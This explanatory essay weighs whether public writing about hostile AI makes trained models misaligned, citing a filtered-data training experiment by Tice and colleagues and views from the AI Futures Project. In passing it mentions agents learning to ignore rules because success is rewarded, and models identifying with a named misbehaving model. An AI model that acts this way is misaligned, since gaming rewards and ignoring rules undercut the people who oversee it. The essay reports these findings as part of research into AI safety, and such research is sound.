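Writing about AI that behaves well would probably do more to prevent hostile models than writing nothing about AI. Tice and colleagues trained a model on filtered text, which gives a rough idea of what might have happened if people had hardly written about AI. After post-training, it scored 28 percent, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text and 9 percent for the model with positive documents.

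If one writer stopped writing about hostile AI, it would make almost no difference to how models behave. A 1,000-word column is roughly 1,300 tokens, so it would take more than four million columns to equal the negative documents that Tice and colleagues spread through training. Those documents raised the score by only 6 points before post-training and did not raise it afterward. The AI Futures Project likewise calls anything it writes "a drop in the ocean".

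There are two reasons not to rely entirely on this argument. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed amount of text could influence a model however much other text it learns from. If it could, more training text would offer less protection. Text about a particular model may also have more influence than text about AI in general. The AI Futures Project mentions an expert who worried that a later model might identify with a named model in a report of misbehaviour, which is more plausible because Claude behaves differently under another name. But developers can leave such reports out of their training data, and the public needs to know what the models did.

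Self-censorship might also lead careful researchers to stop publishing, while film studios would go on making films about killer robots. Policymakers would lose analysis of dangers that do not come from stories, such as agents that learn to ignore rules because they are rewarded for success. Companies could still collect the text that already exists. Website owners can try to keep discussions of misaligned AI away from the programs that gather training data without limiting what readers can see, but no method is foolproof.

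Quanta Magazine argued that frightening stories about AI reveal more about people than about language models. That distinction is harder to draw if models learn some of their behavior from such stories. Even so, the AI Futures Project thinks the burden should be on developers. It compares a superintelligence whose values depended on pretraining text to a self-driving car that chose its destination from everything people had ever written. Asking people never to mention Death Valley would be a poor way to make that car safe.

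However, companies may neglect these remedies, and outsiders usually cannot inspect what goes into a model. Writers who are still worried could describe both what a dangerous AI might do and what a trustworthy one would do in the same situation. This keeps the warning and is close to what the positive documents did. The AI Futures Project said it was working on a version of its scenario in which the AIs are aligned and everything goes well.
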